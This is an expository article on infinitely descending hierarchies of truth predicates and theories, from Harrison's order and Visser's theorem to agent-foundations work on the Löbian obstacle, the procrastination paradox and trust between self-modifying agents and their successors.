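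The survey *An introduction to the Scott complexity of countable structures* (2020) sketches a construction of Harrison's order. It starts with a computable tree of finite sequences of numbers that has infinite branches, none of them hyperarithmetic. One sequence comes below another if it extends it, or if it has the smaller number at the first place where they differ. Each infinite branch therefore gives an infinite descent. Conversely, one can recover an infinite branch from any infinite descent by solving a halting problem about the descent. A hyperarithmetic descent would therefore give a hyperarithmetic branch, so no infinite descent is hyperarithmetic. Harrison's order begins with a copy of all the computable well-orderings, laid end to end. Copies of that initial stretch follow, arranged like the rational numbers, so one can descend through them forever.

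Every pseudo-well-ordering nevertheless has a lowest element. If it had none, a program could find an endless descent by repeatedly searching for a lower element. Likewise, every non-empty set of elements that arithmetic can define has a lowest member. Nonstandard models of PA are similar, since c, c − 1, c − 2 and so on go down forever without reaching 0, but Harrison's order consists of ordinary numbers in an unusual arrangement.

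Suppose each element a of such an order has a truth predicate Tr_a, which applies to sentences whose truth predicates all belong to lower elements. Along a well-ordering, we can define these predicates from the bottom up. That method fails along a pseudo-well-ordering, but an indirect argument shows that suitable truth sets can still exist. If only well-orderings had them, a computable order would be a well-ordering exactly when some set of numbers met certain arithmetical conditions. A classical theorem rules out any such definition of the well-orderings. So some order with an endless descent also has truth sets, and a refinement of the argument shows that some pseudo-well-ordering does. *Self-referential theories* (2020) shows similarly that theories that refer to one another can all be true even when their order has an endless descent.

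Any endless descent a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on gives a chain of languages like Kripke's, in which Lₙ contains the truth predicates at aₙ and below. The predicate at aₙ is a truth predicate for Lₙ₊₁, and every language in the chain is about the ordinary numbers.

### Why Visser's argument does not apply

Kripke describes Yablo's paradox as a key to interpreting the result. We can see where Visser's argument fails by trying to write the paradoxical sentences in this hierarchy. For each level a, let V_a be the claim that Tr_a does not hold of V_b for any lower level b. The lowest level has no levels below it, so its sentence is true. Every other V_a is false, because Tr_a holds of the sentence at the lowest level. These truth values are consistent, much like the ones in Visser's truncated hierarchies.

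To restore the paradox, we would have to restrict the sentences to the levels a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, which have no lowest member. The sentence at level aₙ would then need a formula that picks out all the later levels of the descent. This is easy in Visser's hierarchy, because its levels are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on in order of descent, but no arithmetical formula picks out the later levels in Kripke's chain.

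A formula containing truth predicates might pick out the descent, but the sentence at aₙ may use only the predicates at aₙ and below. If one formula scheme could pick out the rest of the descent at every step using only the predicates available there, Visser's argument would show that the hierarchy has no standard model. The hierarchy does have one, so no such scheme exists. A language high up in the hierarchy might still define the descent, but at some point further down that definition would no longer be available.

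For the same reason, we cannot turn Kripke's chain into a model of Visser's theory by renaming its predicates Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on. A truth predicate applies to sentences that contain truth predicates of their own, sometimes inside further quoted sentences. To translate the codes of these sentences, each language would have to be able to express which element of the order comes first in the descent, which second, and so on.

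A theorem of John Steel's about computability locates the difference more exactly. The jump of a set A is the halting problem for programs that may consult A. As Lutz and Walsh (2019), in *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies*, state the theorem, no infinite sequence of sets A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on meets both of these conditions:

- Each Aₙ is powerful enough to compute the jump of Aₙ₊₁.
- A fixed arithmetical condition singles out Aₙ₊₁, given Aₙ.

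In a standard model, Visser's truth predicates would meet both conditions of Steel's theorem. Every halting question about Trₙ₊₁ can be expressed as a sentence to which Trₙ applies, so Trₙ decides it. And a number k falls under Trₙ₊₁ exactly when Trₙ holds of the sentence Trₙ₊₁(k), so Trₙ determines Trₙ₊₁. We attach the number n to each set so that the same condition works at every level. Steel's theorem thus gives another proof of Visser's. This proof does not use the sentences Yₙ, which is a further reason not to blame the paradox on how we construct them, although the theory of the jump has its own diagonal arguments.

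The truth sets in Kripke's chain meet only the first condition. Each determines the truth set at any lower level we name, but no arithmetical rule selects the levels that make up the descent. So Forster and Yablo were right that separating the levels is not enough. But a Tarskian hierarchy can descend forever and still have a standard model if its languages cannot define the sequence of descending levels.

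Such a hierarchy can also contain ungrounded sentences that are not paradoxical. Let U_a be the claim that Tr_a holds of U_b for every lower level b. If an endless descent starts from a, checking U_a leads to ever lower levels, so U_a is ungrounded by Kripke's informal definition. But U_a must be true, because if it were false, some lower U_b would be false, then another below that, and so on. Always choosing the false lower sentence whose level has the smallest code number would give a descent in which each level determines the next, which Steel's theorem rules out.

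Definability matters similarly when an endless sequence consists of theories instead of languages. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) studied sequences in which each theory proves a form of consistency for the next. Whether such sequences exist depends on how complex their definitions are allowed to be, and on whether each theory has to identify the next one using that definition.

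## Endless chains of trust in agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers there encountered endless sequences of theories while asking how an artificial agent could rely on a proof when deciding to rewrite itself or build a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that proof seemed suitable because a proof from true axioms adds no independent chance of disaster at each rewrite. Even if each such chance were small, the total risk would grow with the number of rewrites.

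### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that departs from its default action only after checking a proof, in some theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose the alternative is to build a successor of the same design that uses a theory T′. The successor will take either its own default action or one that T′ proves to be at least as good. To approve the successor, the first agent must therefore prove in T that T′ is sound, meaning that what T′ proves about actions is true.

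Löb's theorem rules out the natural choice of letting the successor use the same theory. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A" for some sentence A. Then T together with not-A proves that T does not prove A, or equivalently that T together with not-A is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. T together with not-A is therefore inconsistent, so T proves A.

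A theory that proved its own soundness for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence. In particular, Fallenstein and Soares's agent would have a proof that any action is at least as good as the default. MIRI researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

One way around it is to give each successor a weaker theory. We can start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and seven times add axioms stating that the current theory is sound. An agent with the strongest theory can then build a successor with the next strongest, and so on. After seven rebuilds, the agent has only ZFC and cannot approve a successor by the same argument. A longer sequence only delays this, but a descending sequence with no last theory might avoid it.

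### The soundness waterfall

The simplest such sequence has theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each consisting of PA and axioms stating that the next theory is sound. The diagonal lemma shows that the definition is legitimate, but all the theories are inconsistent.

1. Suppose PA proves X. Every Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, since a sound theory does not prove 0 = 1. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is X.
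3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and steps 1 and 2 now show that X is true.

Step 2 relies on PA being able to prove a general claim, that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff removed that general claim in 2013 while keeping all its instances. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Their Tₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

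ψ(n) → ∀x (Tₙ₊₁ proves ⌜φ(ẋ)⌝ → φ(x))

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on by direct calculation, so each theory still proves the next one sound. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

Jacob Hilton proved that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. His proof starts by assuming, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some least number n codes a contradiction, and the condition in the axioms of Tₙ fails, so Tₙ proves nothing beyond PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus the soundness of PA, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory in this finite tower is sound, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and would then prove its own consistency, so ZFC would be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

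As in the consistency proof for Visser's theory, cutting off the endless descent makes it harmless. Here the cut comes at the first number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, any such number is nonstandard.

### The procrastination paradox

Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that the theories in a soundness waterfall have only nonstandard models. In 2013, Yudkowsky illustrated the theorem with the procrastination paradox, a story about a button.

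An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It can press the button now or leave the decision to its successor, which will face the same choice. The agent reasons that the successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Since the agent trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button either way and leaves the decision to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

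We can turn the story into a proof of the theorem. The diagonal lemma lets us define the agents so that agent n presses the button exactly when Tₙ does not prove "some agent after n presses it". We reason in Tₙ. If agent n + 1 presses the button, then some agent after n does. If it does not, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 presses it, and since Tₙ₊₁ is sound, some agent does. So Tₙ proves that some agent after n presses the button. This holds for every n, so no agent presses it, and each Tₙ has proved a false statement about the ordinary natural numbers.

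If a program can list the axioms of all the theories, each theory is even ω-inconsistent. PA can check the proof that leads any particular agent not to press the button. So for each agent, T₀ proves that the agent does not press it, but T₀ also proves that some agent does. In the version with the condition ψ(n), T₀ also proves that ZFC is inconsistent, because PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, every agent has its proof and none presses the button, which contradicts T₀'s theorem that some agent does.

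As with Kripke's chain, definability matters, because the proof needs a formula that describes the whole sequence of theories. Without one, an endless chain of sound theories can exist, by much the same argument that produced Kripke's truth sets along an order with no definable descent. But an agent could not use such a chain. If it chose each successor by running a program, it would reach the end of the order after finitely many rebuilds, since otherwise the program would define an endless descent, which the order doesn't have.

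Fallenstein and Soares point out that ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. An agent using ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. A good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not guarantee this. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues fails in almost the same way, as do reflective oracles, which came out of that logic. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random where a definite answer would produce something like the liar paradox. Suppose each agent must press the button unless the oracle answers that a later agent is certain to press it. The only consistent answer at every stage is that a later agent is certain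 to press it, but this is compatible with nobody pressing it.

### Demski's descending truth predicates

In a short forum post, *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, Abram Demski (2015) observed that Tarski's hierarchy has the same structure as the finite tower of soundness axioms, and asked whether truth predicates could also descend forever. Demski proposed reversing Tarski's T-schema, which gives exactly Visser's hierarchy, although the post mentions only Tarski and Yablo.

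Demski suspected that the reversed schema was inconsistent. Let Tₙ now be PA with the T-sentences for Trₙ and all later predicates. According to the post, Tₙ may be able to use Trₙ to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, which would give the simple waterfall and its contradiction, but Demski had not checked this in detail. The argument cannot work with the T-sentences alone, because Visser's theory is consistent with either local or uniform T-sentences.

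The suggested proof would show that Trₙ holds of every axiom of Tₙ₊₁ and that the rules of logic lead from truths to truths, and then use induction on the length of proofs. That requires three things that the T-sentences do not supply:

- General laws for compound sentences, such as "for all A and B, if Trₙ holds of 'if A then B' and of A, it holds of B".
- Induction for formulas that contain truth predicates.
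- The single statement that Trₙ holds of every axiom of Tₙ₊₁.

We can add the first two and keep the theory consistent, because Visser's truncated models satisfy them. The third fails in those models. A predicate beyond the cut holds of nothing, so its T-sentence for "2 + 2 = 4", which is an axiom, is false. Tₙ does prove, for each axiom of Tₙ₊₁ separately, that Trₙ holds of it, but proving that Trₙ holds of every axiom from these cases would require the ω-rule. If we instead add the general statement at every level, and let it cover the corresponding additions to the later theories, each theory proves the next one sound. PA can then prove this for all the theories at once, and the contradiction follows, so Demski's suspicion is correct for this stronger system.

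To avoid the expected contradiction, Demski put the condition ψ(n) in front of the T-sentences for Trₙ. The post then uses Yablo's list to argue that the new theory is unsound. The theory refutes every sentence on the list, but if all of them are false, each of them is true.

The theory can refute them without the ω-rule only if a sentence can quantify over levels, as in "for every m greater than n, sentence m is not true at level m". Visser's separate predicates do not allow this, but the conclusion still holds for them. PA proves each ψ(n), so the theory contains all of Visser's T-sentences and has no standard model.

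A comment under *Waterfall Truth Predicates* proposes replacing Demski's condition with the condition that no number up to and including n codes a contradiction in ZFC. The change matters because a truth predicate applies to sentences from all later levels. In a soundness waterfall, each theory has axioms about only the next one, so one failed condition breaks the chain. In the hierarchy of truth predicates, Demski's condition would disable only the levels whose numbers code a contradiction, leaving infinitely many others. If sentences can quantify over levels, we can then restrict Halbach and Rossi's derivation of a contradiction to the remaining levels, so the theory is inconsistent. The comment's condition would disable every level from the first contradiction onward.

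Hilton's proof then carries over. If ZFC were inconsistent, only finitely many truth predicates would remain, and we could define them from the bottom up over the ordinary numbers. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The comment doesn't specify which formulas count as being about later levels once the level is a variable. The repair guarantees only consistency, since the theory still contains all of Visser's T-sentences.

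### Trusting only consistency

There is an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves something weaker about the next. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA with the single axiom

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

Hilton's method again shows that all these theories are consistent, assuming that ZFC is. They are therefore also sound, because the only axiom of Tₙ beyond PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is true. In a soundness waterfall, by contrast, consistency is not enough to make the axioms true.

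Trusting the next theory's consistency is enough for some purposes. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that every number has a property that a program can check. If some number lacked the property, PA would prove that this number lacks it, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in Tₙ, so Tₙ proves that all such universal theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable, the goal means that at every time t a program would find the world still intact.

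"Someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form. A consistent theory can prove a false claim that a number with some property exists, as PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" does. An agent using Fallenstein's chain therefore has no general reason to believe its successor's proof that someone will press the button later, so the procrastination argument fails.

The chain is necessary even though T₀ already proves everything the later theories prove, because an agent using T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀. Each theory proves something that the next does not, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. This is because the ordinals never increase along the chain, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

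### Is infinity the problem?

Some readers in online discussions doubted that the paradox revealed a problem worth solving, because nobody can pass a task on forever in a finite universe and many ways of making decisions fail when there is no deadline. If successors must follow a well-founded order, such as a countdown, someone eventually presses the button. If the agent discounts the future, so that later times count for less, it has a reason to press the button now.

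The point about discounting is largely right. Fallenstein and Soares show that, if the utilities and weights are computable, comparing two discounted totals is a universal claim of the kind Fallenstein's chain can handle. The first action is at least as good as the second if, for all time limits m and n, the first action's utility up to m plus the most it could still gain after m is at least the second action's utility up to n. A program can check this for any given m and n. No consistent theory containing PA proves a false claim of this form, so even an agent relying on the theories of a soundness waterfall would not accept a false comparison.

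But discounting does not remove the Löbian obstacle. The agent still has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent, and no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Discounting also changes the goal. It implies that after some date the end of a flourishing civilisation would make almost no difference, which many people would reject. A countdown leaves a last agent that cannot approve a successor, and the endless chain was introduced to avoid that.

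Defenders of the problem also reply that people can see at once, even in the infinite case, that the button will never be pressed unless someone presses it at a particular time, so a formal account of reasoning that leaves this out is incomplete. Yudkowsky admitted that the 2013 work was far from how a realistic AI would operate, but compared it to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. He argued that someone who cannot do that is too confused about chess to build a program that plays it with limited resources.

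### Trust without proofs

More recent work has moved from proofs to probabilities. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this with several results about when an agent would leave its future decisions alone. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no incentive to change them.

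Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. In one version, an agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, such an agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because a plan that produces the same behaviour without rewriting does equally well. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every choice and the agent never has to trust a later decision.

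In a second version, the agent chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose later. The proof compares forcing a later choice now with leaving it to the agent's future self. The agent has no reason to force the choice if it expects its later decision to be as good as the best one it could pick in advance. The proof assumes this expectation, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. The proof also assumes that each self-modification changes only one later choice, and it uses probabilities about the agent's own probabilities without showing how to compute them.

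A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-like assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by at most some amount, rewriting itself can look better by at most that amount. This incentive would disappear only if learning reduced the error to zero across all the later choices the agent might change, and the relaxed theorem does not show that it will.

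Other researchers are also working on the problem, and *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists a small result by James Payor from May 2025. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as preliminary sketches and say the main thing missing is a theory of agents that have not yet worked out the consequences of their beliefs. Neither their paper nor that of Fallenstein and Soares cites Visser, so the link between the two literatures is structural.
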